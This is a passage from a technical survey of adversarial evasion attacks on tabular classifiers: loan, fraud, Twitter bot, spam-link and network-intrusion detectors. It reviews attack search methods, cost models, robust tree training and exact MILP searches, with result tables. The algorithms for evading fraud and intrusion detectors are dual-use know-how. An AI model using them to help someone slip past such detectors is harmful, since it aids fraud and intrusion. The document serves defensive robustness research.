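CAA attacked all five botnet networks under the same rules, with the same frozen features and budget, but their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 95.3% (last column of the table). On the credit data it ranged from 0% to 53.6%. If the rules themselves blocked harmful changes, all five botnet networks should have benefited. Robustness seems to depend on whether the changes that the rules still permit affect a particular model.

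Some networks again appeared robust on botnet data only because the search was short. TabNet's robust accuracy fell to zero at 100 generations. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for 200 generations, the robust accuracy of two more of the five networks fell below 40%, and at 1,000 generations it reached zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even after 1,000 generations.

It isn't clear why STG and TabTransformer stayed robust. STG learns to ignore some features, so it may give little weight to the ones the attacker can change. But TabTransformer has no such mechanism, and CAA reduced its robust accuracy on the credit data to 7.9%. Neither network's robustness is certified, so a stronger attack might still succeed. Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA on adversarially trained models, with mixed results.

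### Mining the rules from the table itself

The loan and botnet attacks depend on rules that people wrote down. This works for an instalment formula, which is exact and public, but most datasets come without a list of rules. CaFA, which outperformed the 2021 attacks on phishing data, obtains its rules from the dataset itself. In their main tests of CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues used denial constraints, each of which compares two records.

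On the bank data, a denial constraint might forbid two clients with the same number of earlier calls from having different results from the earlier campaign. This does not hold in general, since two clients who each had one call may have responded differently. But it does hold when the bank had never called one of the two, because every such client has the result "unknown". CaFA therefore pairs each rule with one or more reference records from the training data, selecting those with which the rule holds most often.

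The mining algorithm allows a rule to fail for up to 1% of pairs of records, so a few malformed records don't eliminate it, whereas they would with Valiant's algorithm. To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each feature only with the same feature in another record. The resulting rules contain no arithmetic, so no single rule could express the instalment formula, and a large set of them could only approximate it.

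A larger set of rules is stricter. On the bank data, a set of 100 rules accepted 99.1% of genuine records but detected only 7.1% of those that Ben-Tov and colleagues had altered to break known rules. A set of 7,000 rules with 500 reference records each detected every altered record but accepted only 14% of genuine ones. For their main experiments, the researchers chose 5,000 rules with one reference record each, which detected 75.1% of altered records and accepted 88.3% of genuine ones.

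The choice of rules greatly affects how robust the model appears. CaFA's success rate on the bank data was about 78% under the loosest rules and about 30% under the 5,000 rules. False rules may again explain part of this drop.

The next table shows the effect of CaFA's solver. Except in the last two columns, each cell gives the percentage of altered records before and after the repair, for a standard neural network under the 5,000 rules. The last two columns show the percentage of records that C-PGD and MoEvA2 made both valid and misclassified under the same rules.

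| Dataset | Valid | Misclassified | Both | C-PGD: both | MoEvA2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 49.6 → 93.3 | 94.0 → 63.5 | 47.4 → 58.5 | 3.4 | 43.5 |
| Bank | 16.2 → 66.4 | 78.1 → 44.7 | 16.0 → 27.3 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Census | 20.8 → 61.7 | 87.5 → 65.2 | 20.4 → 32.4 | 25.4 | 20.5 |

The repair made many more records valid but also undid many successful attacks. On the bank data, it raised the share of valid records by 50 percentage points and lowered the share of misclassified ones by 33 points. Overall, the repair still helped the attack on all three datasets. CaFA's repair works better than the solver used in the 2021 credit and botnet tests, probably because CaFA's search changes few features before the repair begins.

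CaFA performed similarly on TabNet, a more complex network, with success rates of 44.1% on phishing, 17.6% on bank and 43.7% on census data. No test compares CaFA with CAA, so it is unclear which attack is stronger.

The published formula for the success rates in the table divides by all test records, including those the model misclassified before the attack (about 11% of the bank data and 14% of the census data). MoEvA2's 8.8% success rate on the bank data is below that 11%, so an attacker could have done about as well by submitting the records unchanged, as long as most of them satisfied the mined rules. MoEvA2's settings probably didn't suit these data, so its low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust. C-PGD did better than MoEvA2 on two of the three datasets, whereas MoEvA2 did better in the 2021 credit and botnet experiments.

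The mined rules also missed relationships that matter in practice. In the trial with real phishing sites, the miner found coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones that relate the shares of different kinds of links on a page. Some repaired records therefore satisfied all the mined rules but described a page that nobody could build.

### Adding rules as a defence

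If rules make attacks harder, a defender might benefit from adding more of them. Simonetto and colleagues tested this idea in 2021. They added a new column for each of several pairs of important free features. The column is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the extended table, and every valid record must have the correct values in the new columns.

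Suppose the average loan is 15,000 dollars and the average income is 70,000. An applicant who earns 60,000 and asks for 16,000 has a 1 in the new column, because only the loan is above average. If an attack lowers the loan to 14,500, neither value is above average, so the column has to change to 0.

These rules can hinder both gradient attacks and MoEvA2. The new column jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. MoEvA2 changes features at random, so it will often change the loan or the column but not both, which makes the record invalid.

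The table shows the success rate of MoEvA2 before and after the change, in per cent. These are 2021 figures.

| Model | Original features | With added columns and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, neural network | 97.5 | 80.4 |
| Botnet, neural network | 100 | 0 |
| Credit, random forest | 41.5 | 19.7 |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Malware, random forest | 39.3 | 28.5 |
| Phishing, random forest | 31.9 | 21.0 |

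C-PGD's success rate on the credit network fell from 9.9% to zero. Combining the new columns with adversarial training lowered MoEvA2's success rate on the credit forest further, to 0.8%.

The attacker in these tests knew the added columns and rules, which is the right assumption for testing a defence. But Simonetto and colleagues used the same search as before and did not adapt it to the new columns. An attacker who knows the formula can recalculate each column after every change, as CAPGD does for instalments. The later tests of CAPGD and CAA did not include this defence.

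The added rules don't prevent any change to the original features, because each combination of loan and income has exactly one correct value for the new column, and the lender's own software would calculate it. An applicant who could ask for 14,500 dollars before can still do so. Any lasting protection must therefore come from how the model changes when it trains on the new columns.

The experiment's distance measure may also have exaggerated the benefit. Changing a new column from 0 to 1 makes the L2 distance at least 1, but the credit budget was 0.2. If the distance included the new columns, no attack within that budget could change any of them. The loan in the example then couldn't fall below its average unless the income rose above its own, although a real applicant could ask for a smaller loan without earning more.

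On the credit network, the defence mostly slowed the search. MoEvA2 reached a success rate of about 84% after 12 generations on the original model, but needed roughly 100 generations to reach it on the defended ones. The most impressive result was on the botnet network, where MoEvA2 failed on every record even after 1,000 generations. But only a test that recalculates the new columns could show whether the retrained network is robust or the search failed to keep those columns consistent.

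Ben-Tov and colleagues propose a variation on this defence, in which the added features follow complicated formulas that denial constraints can't express. This could work against an attacker who has to learn the rules from data, but an attacker who knows the formulas could calculate the features as easily as the defender.

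## Fraud and bot detection: what each change costs the attacker

Frozen features and domain constraints divide changes into possible and impossible ones, but many of the possible changes also cost money. A fraudster can register a new email address for almost nothing, while a different type of payment card costs about $20 on a criminal market. Neither feature is frozen, but changing the card type costs roughly a hundred times as much as changing the email address.

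*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures an attack by what it costs the attacker. It starts with the example of a fraud detector that reads two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A fraudster begins with $200 sent from an Android phone. Attacks on images are usually required to be imperceptible, but it is unclear whether changing the amount to $201 or the device to an iPhone would count as imperceptible. The fraudster also has no reason to keep the change imperceptible, because a $2,000 transaction that gets past the detector is worth ten times as much.

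A cost function c(x, x′) assigns a cost to turning record *x* into record *x′*. It can cover both categorical and numerical features, and can make raising a feature cost more than lowering it. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a more generic measure of effort, the number of standard deviations a feature moves. This measure doesn't require anyone to specify the cost of each change, but it can't show whether an attack is worth its cost.

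### A spending limit or a profit

Kireev and colleagues define two attackers. The first has a fixed spending limit, ε, and looks for a record that the model misclassifies and that satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The second wants a profit. If a successful attack brings in a gain of g(x′), this attacker goes ahead only when

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest acceptable profit. If the changes don't affect the gain, the condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. The profit-seeking attacker therefore has a different spending limit for each record, and it is highest where the gain is highest.

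In their fraud experiment, Kireev and colleagues price changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20. The attacker's gain is the transaction amount. The table applies these prices to two invented transactions.

| Change | Cost | Within a $10 limit? | Profit on $15 | Profit on $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | yes | $14.90 | $499.90 |
| Device and email | $0.30 | yes | $14.70 | $499.70 |
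| Card | $20.00 | no | −$5.00 | $480.00 |
| All three | $20.30 | no | −$5.30 | $479.70 |

Suppose the detector accepts either transaction only if the attacker changes the card. An attacker with a $10 spending limit fails on both. An attacker who only wants to avoid a loss gives up on the $15 transaction but makes $480 on the other. A defender who tested the detector only with the $10 limit would miss the more expensive fraud.

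### Searching for the cheapest way through

To find these attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat the possible records as points on a graph. Two points are connected if the records differ in one feature, and the length of the connection is the price of that change. Their search works as follows:

1. List every affordable record that differs from the current one in a single feature.
2. For each, divide the rise in the model's score for the desired class by the price of the change.
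3. Move to the record with the highest result.
4. Stop when the model's decision changes or no affordable change remains.

Suppose a new device raises the score by 0.02, a new email domain by 0.03 and a new card by 0.40. The gains per dollar are then 0.20, 0.15 and 0.02, so the search changes the device first, although the card has by far the largest effect on the score.

This search needs the model's scores but not its parameters. It can waste money because an early purchase may turn out to be unnecessary. On the fraud data, its attacks cost 1.8 times as much on average as those found by a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack. The median attack cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times that. At the prices above, this could happen if an attack involved buying a card when a new email domain would have been enough.

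Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on about 600,000 financial transactions, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts, which included bots. They avoided features that depend on one another, so the attacks did not have to satisfy relationships between columns. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over logistic regression, a tree ensemble and the neural network TabNet.

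| Data | Lower limit | Higher limit | Cost at most equal to gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ($10 and $30) | 45.3 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 68.2 |
| Twitter bots ($1,000 and $10,000) | 80.2 | 85.4 | 21.6 | 87.0 |

The Twitter results are the best evidence here that the cost of changing features can protect a model. With $1,000 to spend, the attacker could disguise 80% of the accounts, but only 22% could be disguised at a profit. However, Kireev and colleagues used an account's number of followers as the attacker's gain, in effect valuing each follower at $1. The detector would look less safe if each follower were worth more.

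The 68.2% success rate on the fraud data with no cost limit may be an error. The rate was 56.6% with a $30 limit, and removing that limit should not raise it, because all three changes together cost $20.30. Broader versions of the search with no limit succeeded on only 56% to 57% of records.

The results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Attackers could get almost every fraud record past TabNet, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model classified only 62% of transactions correctly.

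On the loan data, the attacker's average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the whole loan counts as gain. Kireev and colleagues priced a new phone number at $10, a temporary transfer of a car at $100 and a forged diploma at $1,000. Changing every feature on their list except income and external credit scores would cost about $4,340, which is little compared with a loan of half a million dollars.

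Outside credit scores cost more to change, and their price isn't proportional to the size of the change. An applicant can pay someone with excellent credit to share an account, a practice called piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1. The cost of raising a score from *x* to *x′* is then

$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

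Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.9 to 0.95 takes one deal. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 takes two deals, which cost $20,000 in total. Kireev and colleagues don't present this as fully realistic, since agencies do not publish how they calculate scores.

### Training a model against a budget

In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels. The graph search is too slow for this because each example can need thousands of queries to the model. Kireev and colleagues instead use a version of PGD with a projection adapted to prices, so that each step ends within the spending limit. To do this, they let categories change by fractions. Changing one card type to another costs $20, so moving halfway costs $10.

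To train a model against a profit-seeking attacker, the defender assumes a separate limit on what the attacker will spend to alter each record, based on how much the attacker would gain from it. This concentrates protection on valuable transactions. The table shows the resulting accuracy on unaltered fraud data.

| Training | Assumed limit or minimum profit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 77% |
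| Spending limit | $1, $3, $10, $30 | 73%, 72%, 69%, 66% |
| Minimum profit | $500, $200, $100, $50 | 75%, 73%, 70%, 69% |
| Minimum profit | $20, $10, $0 | 69%, 66%, 68% |
| All changeable features removed | any | 68.5% |

The training worked when its assumptions about the attacker were correct. An attacker with a spending limit made substantial profits only by spending more than the defender had planned for. On the fraud data, a profit-seeking attacker succeeded only by accepting a smaller profit than the defender had assumed in training.

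The simplest alternative, shown in the last row of the table, is to remove the features an attacker can change, so that changing them can't fool the model. On the fraud data, this model was about as accurate as the one trained with a $10 limit and more accurate than the one trained with a $30 limit. On the Twitter data, removing the features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so Kireev and colleagues did not test cost-aware training there. Cost-aware training is more useful for loans, where removing the features cut accuracy from 68% to 55.6%, close to guessing. Training with limits of up to $1,000 kept it at about 67%.

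Some of the accuracy lost on the fraud data was probably lost to protection against changes that no real attacker can make. No combination of the three changes costs between $0.30 and $20, so limits of $1, $3 and $10 allow a real attacker the same changes. Accuracy still fell from 73% to 69% as the limit rose, probably because training with a $10 limit includes records with half-changed cards, which no fraudster can own. The published definition also doesn't stop a category from moving further than one full change, so a larger limit allows even less realistic records.

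A defence can be useless if it is trained against the wrong type of attacker. On the loan data, training against attackers with a fixed spending limit did little to stop profit-seeking ones, and with a limit of $4,000 it sometimes increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers also helped against those with a fixed limit. With a minimum profit of $1 million, it reduced the attack success rate on loans by 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit-seeking attackers when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

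When the attacker could also change the transaction amount, and with it the gain, both kinds of training still helped, but lowering the attacker's minimum profit in training no longer reliably made the model more robust. Some models trained with a high minimum profit were more robust than others trained with a low one, possibly because training assumed a fixed gain.

### Building costs into the splits of a tree

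Adversarial training with PGD needs gradients, which tree ensembles don't have. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead use the attacker's costs to choose where each tree splits the data. They rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and allow the attacker larger changes where the cost is lower.

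Their main test is a detector of spam links on Twitter with 25 features. Spammers often send a link through a chain of redirects. Making the chain longer has a negligible cost, while making it shorter has a low cost because the spammer loses flexibility. Shortening the geographical distance the chain covers has a high cost, because spammers rely on compromised machines and can't easily choose where those are.

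An ordinary tree picks the feature and threshold that best separate spam from legitimate links. Chen and colleagues pick the split that works best after an attack:

1. For each possible threshold, find the training records close enough to cross it.
2. Place each of these records on whichever side makes the split worse.
3. Measure how well the split still separates the two classes.
4. Choose the feature and threshold with the best result.

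Suppose an attacker can raise the length of the chain by 9% of its range and lower it by 6%. If a split's threshold is halfway along the range, at 0.5, the attacker can move any record between 0.41 and 0.56 across it. If the attacker can move a feature by only 3% in either direction, only records between 0.47 and 0.53 can cross, so a split on that feature loses less of its value. The tree therefore tends to rely on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

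To measure the benefit, Chen and colleagues ran an attack that uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the exact lowest-cost change that evades detection. A weak search therefore can't make a detector look more robust than it is, as it can in many tests of neural networks. The next table compares several of their detectors. For the cost-aware models, the four percentages are the changes allowed during training for features of negligible, low, medium and high cost.

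| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Evasion cost, high-cost changes impossible | Evasion cost, high-cost changes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Uniform, 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Uniform, 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost-aware A: 8, 4, 2, 0% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Cost-aware B: 12, 6, 3, 0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
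| Cost-aware C: 9, 6, 3, 3% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

Evading Model B costs 10.6 times as much as evading the ordinary model, the largest increase among the cost-aware models. But false alarms on the 71,070 legitimate test links rose from about 630 to about 2,900.

Chen and colleagues measure cost in shares of each feature's range, counting low-cost changes double and medium-cost changes four times, so the factor of 10.6 is not a ratio of dollar amounts. An evasion cost of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by 10.6% of its range, so a small change can be enough to evade even the improved model. But the attack treats the features as independent and could produce a chain that passes through more countries than it has servers. A real spammer's cost might therefore be higher.

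The uniform models use an older training method with the same limit for every feature. With a 10% limit, the uniform model had a higher evasion cost than any of the cost-aware models, but it wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate links. At similar accuracy, model B's evasion cost was about 1.3 times that of the uniform model with a 3% limit. Some of this advantage may come from Chen and colleagues' improvements to the training algorithm rather than from the costs. On four other datasets, those improvements alone increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by a factor of 1.25 on average.

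### Where the prices come from

The prices in both studies are the researchers' own estimates. Kireev and colleagues took some of theirs from criminal marketplaces and describe others as hypothetical. Chen and colleagues based their four cost classes on knowledge of how spammers operate.

Newer data show how much such prices can vary. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracks the daily price of the text-message verifications that people buy to open fake accounts, across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts.

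These figures show that a single price can't represent every country or month. They don't directly test the $10 that Kireev and colleagues assumed for a SIM card, since a verification gives the buyer only one use of a number. Success rates also differ between providers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the same listed price, a working account verified through the first would cost more than four times as much.

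Reuse can lower the price further. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, notes that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers can spread its cost over many accounts. The cost functions above assign the full price to every altered record. If a fraudster can use a $20 card for ten transactions, the card costs $2 per transaction, and the $15 transaction in the earlier example becomes profitable.

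### When the prices are wrong

A linear model shows how a wrong price can undo a defence. Suppose the features can take any value and each has a weight wᵢ and a price pᵢ per unit. If the costs add up, the attacker does best by spending the whole budget *B* on the feature that gives the most score per dollar. The largest possible reduction in the score is

B × max(|wᵢ| / pᵢ)

This is a special case of a result in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023). It implies that a defender can safely give more weight to features that cost the attacker more to change.

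If a defence sets weights in proportion to what each feature costs an attacker to change, a feature that costs $1 per unit might have a weight of 1 and one that costs $20 a weight of 20. Spending $10 on either lowers the score by 10. If the second feature's price then falls to $5, spending $10 on it lowers the score by 40. The defence created this weakness by basing the weights on the old prices. With weights of 1 on both features, the price drop would not have helped the attacker, because the first feature would still have lowered the score more per dollar.

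Mistakes about the price of cheap features can matter even more. An attacker with $10 can change a feature by 100 units if each unit costs $0.10, but by 200 units if the true price is $0.05. A five-cent error hardly matters for a feature that costs $20 per unit. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any error in the relative costs, however small, there are data on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs is wrong half the time under the true ones. They construct those data to be as unfavourable as possible, so the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to a typical fraud detector. They also find large losses for two classes with ordinary bell-shaped distributions when there are many features.

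Kireev and colleagues suggest that defenders need only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that resists a cheap attack will also resist it if it costs more. This reasoning holds when only fraudsters change their records, although underestimating their costs can reduce the model's accuracy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that the reasoning can fail when honest people change theirs too.

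Suppose qualified loan applicants score 7, unqualified ones score 5, and the lender believes any applicant can raise their score by up to 3 points. If the lender is right, a threshold of 9 works because only qualified applicants can reach it. If applicants can actually gain only 1 point, that threshold rejects everyone, whereas a threshold of 7 would have accepted all the qualified applicants and no others.

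Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose training against a range of plausible costs and minimising the worst-case loss. The guarantee holds only if the true cost lies within that range.

Chen and colleagues' results include a small test of the same problem. In the last column of the table above, high-cost changes become possible, at three times the cost of negligible ones, and medium-cost changes cost slightly less than before. The evasion cost of model A, which was trained as if high-cost changes could never happen, fell by almost half, from 0.099 to 0.051. The lower cost of medium-cost changes can explain a fall of at most 25%, so some of the lowest-cost attacks must have used features that the training had treated as frozen. The evasion cost of model C, which was trained to allow for small changes to those features, fell by only 13%. Model C was slightly less accurate than model A on unaltered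 links, at 97.8% instead of 98.2%.

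## Network-flow detectors when the attacker controls only its own side

Researchers rarely have prices like these for network traffic. Most experiments on intrusion detectors use a simpler limit: the attacker can change what its own machine sends but not how the other side replies. Experiments published in 2026 got very different results under this limit. In one, two tree ensembles still detected more than 99% of the altered malicious flows. In another, attacks made language models misclassify an average of 29% to 69% of the flows that the models had previously classified correctly, depending on the dataset.

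### Four detectors with 42 free features

Zaro trained detectors on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of five days of benign and malicious traffic. About 1.7 million distinct flows remained after cleaning. The malicious flows belong to six families: denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnets and attacks on websites.

The 42 free features describe the sender's packets, the timing and duration of the flow, and measures that combine both directions, such as bytes per second. The other 40 features, including everything about the server's packets, the TCP flags and the protocol, are fixed.

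The detectors were a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees and two neural networks. One was a convolutional network, which applies small filters along the row of features. The other, an FT-Transformer, learns which features to consider together. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that 1% of benign validation flows caused false alarms. Before any attack, all four detected at least 99.9% of the malicious flows.

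The threshold makes evasion harder, because an altered flow has to score below the most suspicious 1% of benign flows. With detectors this accurate, the threshold is probably well below the usual cut-off of 50%.

Zaro altered the malicious flows in six ways:

- **Random signs.** Each free feature moves by the full budget, up or down at random. This is a control, since it uses no information about the model.
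- **FGSM, transferred.** The attack runs on a substitute neural network.
- **PGD, transferred.** This uses ten steps on the same substitute.
- **PGD, white-box.** The attack runs directly on each of the two neural detectors.
- **SimBA.** The attack goes through the free features in random order, tries the full budget in each direction, and keeps any change that lowers the detector's score. It makes two passes.
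- **Tree-aware search.** This works like SimBA but also tries values just on either side of the thresholds at which the model's trees split.

The last method handles a case that SimBA misses. Suppose a tree gives a low score only to mean packet sizes between 300 and 400 bytes, and the budget lets the attacker choose any size from 100 to 500. SimBA tries only 100 and 500, so it never tries a size that gets a low score.

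Each cell in the table shows the percentage of malicious flows detected, first at a budget of 0.2, which lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and then at 0.5, the stress test.

| Method | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.9, 99.9 | 99.9, 96.7 | 99.7, 98.8 |
| FGSM, transferred | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.9, 99.9 | 99.7, 78.9 | 99.6, 97.3 |
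| PGD, transferred | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.9, 99.9 | 99.7, 75.8 | 99.7, 97.4 |
| PGD, white-box | – | – | 97.0, 22.0 | 98.7, 82.4 |
| SimBA | 99.8, 99.8 | 99.8, 99.3 | 90.9, 18.7 | 94.6, 66.7 |
| Tree-aware search | 99.7, 99.3 | 99.7, 99.2 | – | – |

The tree ensembles withstood nearly all the attacks. The convolutional network did fairly well at 0.2, but at 0.5 SimBA reduced its detection rate to 18.7%, with results between 7.1% and 31.5% over five training runs. Random changes of the same size left the rate at 96.7%, so the drop came from how the changes were selected, not just their size. The network had the same 40 frozen features as the trees, which shows that freezing them doesn't protect a model by itself. This agrees with the 2020 finding on older data.

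SimBA degraded both neural networks more than white-box PGD did, although PGD has access to their gradients. Ten steps of PGD evidently missed many changes that would have succeeded, so a stronger attack might lower the networks' figures further.

The averages also hide differences between attack families, because about two thirds of the test flows are denial-of-service traffic. If each family counts equally, the worst result at budgets up to 0.2 is still above 99% for both tree ensembles, but falls to 84.7% for the convolutional network and 88.4% for the FT-Transformer.

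The random split into training and test data may also make the detectors look better than they are, because it can put nearly identical flows from one attack session in both sets. When Zaro trained on the earlier flows and tested on the later ones, the convolutional network's worst result at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while both tree ensembles stayed above 98%. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the worst results were 99.8% for the random forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the convolutional network.

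These figures apply only to altered versions of attacks that the detectors had been trained on. Zaro also left one attack family at a time out of the training data. On average, the random forest then detected 76.2% of the omitted family's flows, XGBoost 40.2%, and the neural networks about a quarter.

### Searching a tree ensemble exactly

SimBA and the tree-aware search change one feature at a time, so they can miss attacks that need two changes at once. For example, a hypothetical detector might add the scores of two trees and label a flow malicious if the total is positive.

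- **Tree A** gives 2 points to a flow of fewer than 15 packets. It gives a longer list of packets 3 points if the flow lasts less than 3 seconds and −3 points otherwise.
- **Tree B** gives 1 point to a flow of less than 3 seconds and 2 points to any other.

| Packets | Duration | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 s | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 s | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 s | 2 | 2 | 4 |
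| 20 | 4 s | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The attacker starts with the flow in the first row. Adding packets or extending the flow alone raises the detector's score, so a search that keeps only improvements rejects both changes and stops. Making both changes together gets the flow past the detector.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find such combinations with a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. For the example, let *p* be 1 if the flow has fewer than 15 packets and 0 otherwise, and let *q* be 1 if it lasts less than 3 seconds and 0 otherwise. Each possible output of a tree also gets a variable, which is 1 if the flow ends up there. The program is then

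a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1, a₁ = p, a₂ ≤ q, a₃ ≤ 1 − q

b₁ = q, b₂ = 1 − q

2a₁ + 3a₂ − 3a₃ + b₁ + 2b₂ ≤ 0

The first line describes tree A, the second describes tree B, and the third requires a benign total. The only solution is *p* = *q* = 0, which means the flow must have at least 15 packets over at least 3 seconds.

The program covers every possible value by checking one from each interval between a tree's thresholds, because the tree's output changes only there. This detector, for example, treats 15 packets and 15 million packets alike.

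Freezing a feature fixes its variables. If the attacker cannot change the duration, *q* stays at 1 and no values satisfy all the equations. This infeasibility proves that no number of packets would get this flow past the detector. A budget too small for the duration to reach 3 seconds has the same effect.

The difficulty is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. On one model that they had hardened against attack, the solver ran for more than a day. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that attack programs therefore usually have a time limit. A search that runs out of time doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

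Chen and colleagues used this kind of program to find the cheapest way past their spam detectors. Zaro used it to check whether any permitted change within the budget would bring a flow below the detection threshold. The program also required whole numbers where appropriate and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in order. In the next table, the lower figure includes only flows for which the solver proved that no such change exists. The upper figure also includes flows the solver could not decide.

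| Detector | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% |

In up to 20,640 attempts, the solver found 55 changes that worked and left 49 flows undecided. XGBoost's certified rate at 0.2 rounds to 100.0%, even though the tree-aware search had lowered its detection rate to 99.7%. An exact search can't find fewer successful changes than a partial one on the same flows under the same rules, so the flows or the rules must have differed. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result.

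Each certificate holds for one flow, one trained model, one budget and one list of free features. No run used a budget above 0.5, although some real attackers could change their traffic much more than that. For example, a port scanner that waits an hour between packets instead of a second changes its timing by a factor of 3,600.

The certificates also don't cover attacks that change a frozen feature, as some real attacks would. For example, Zaro's list of frozen features includes the ratio of received to sent traffic, which changes whenever the sender adds packets.

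### Recomputing the derived features

Most of the altered flows were impossible. Zaro checked eight identities that hold for every original flow, such as the formula for the byte rate. On average, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke an identity involving a feature that the attack had changed. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, at least 74% did.

Zaro then repeated the gradient attacks and SimBA, recalculating the derived features after every step. The table shows detection rates, in per cent, with and without this recalculation.

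| Detector | Worst result up to 0.2, unrepaired | Repaired | SimBA at 0.5, unrepaired | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

Enforcing the identities gave the convolutional network almost no protection from SimBA, and none of the differences at 0.5 was statistically significant. The effect was much larger in the botnet experiments, where PGD succeeded on every record without the rules and on none with them. An attacker can satisfy the eight identities by recalculating them, which is easier than satisfying the 360 botnet rules by trial and error.

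The repaired attack was slightly stronger against the FT-Transformer, although an extra rule can't make a perfect attack stronger. Either the search did better by chance, or some recalculated features moved further than the budget allows.

Zaro did not repeat either the tree-aware search or the exact search with the identities enforced. This matters little for the exact search, because within the same limits the identities could only have ruled out more changes.

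### Why the trees held up

Zaro did not expect the tree ensembles to do so well. Kantchelian and colleagues had found boosted trees and random forests easier to fool than every other model they tested on images of handwritten digits, including a neural network. But the attacker in that experiment could change every pixel.

Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker cannot change, such as those describing the server's packets and the TCP flags, but does not test this. The simplest check would be to count these splits and measure how much they contribute to the score.

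*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) found seven features in CIC-IDS2017 that can each separate benign from malicious flows with more than 97% accuracy using a single threshold. Zaro froze four of them, which describe the size of the server's packets, and left free the other three, which describe packet sizes in both directions. A tree ensemble trained on this dataset therefore has strong frozen features available. This is indirect evidence that Zaro's models relied on them, but it doesn't prove that they did.

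None of Zaro's runs let the attacker change all 82 features, so it is unclear how much of the trees' robustness comes from freezing features and how much from the small budget, the low threshold or the trees themselves. Repeating the exact search with every feature free would show how much protection freezing provides, measured by the drop in the certified rate.

### Three classes of controllability

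Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, divides flow features into three classes:

- **Directly controllable** features depend only on the attacker's machine, such as the number of bytes it sends.
- **Indirectly controllable** features are the statistics over many flows described earlier, such as connection rates.
- **Uncontrollable** features depend on the other machine, the network or the monitoring system, such as bytes received and response times.

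Li allows attacks to change only the features an attacker directly controls. Zaro's principle is similar, but the resulting lists differ. A companion paper, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), lists the free features for three of the datasets. On CIC-IDS-2018 they include the TCP flags, the protocol and the initial window size, all of which Zaro froze. Li froze the gaps between packets in both directions, which Zaro left free. Li's freeing of the flags and Zaro's freeing of the gaps are both defensible, since a sender sets its own flags and influences the timing of the whole flow.

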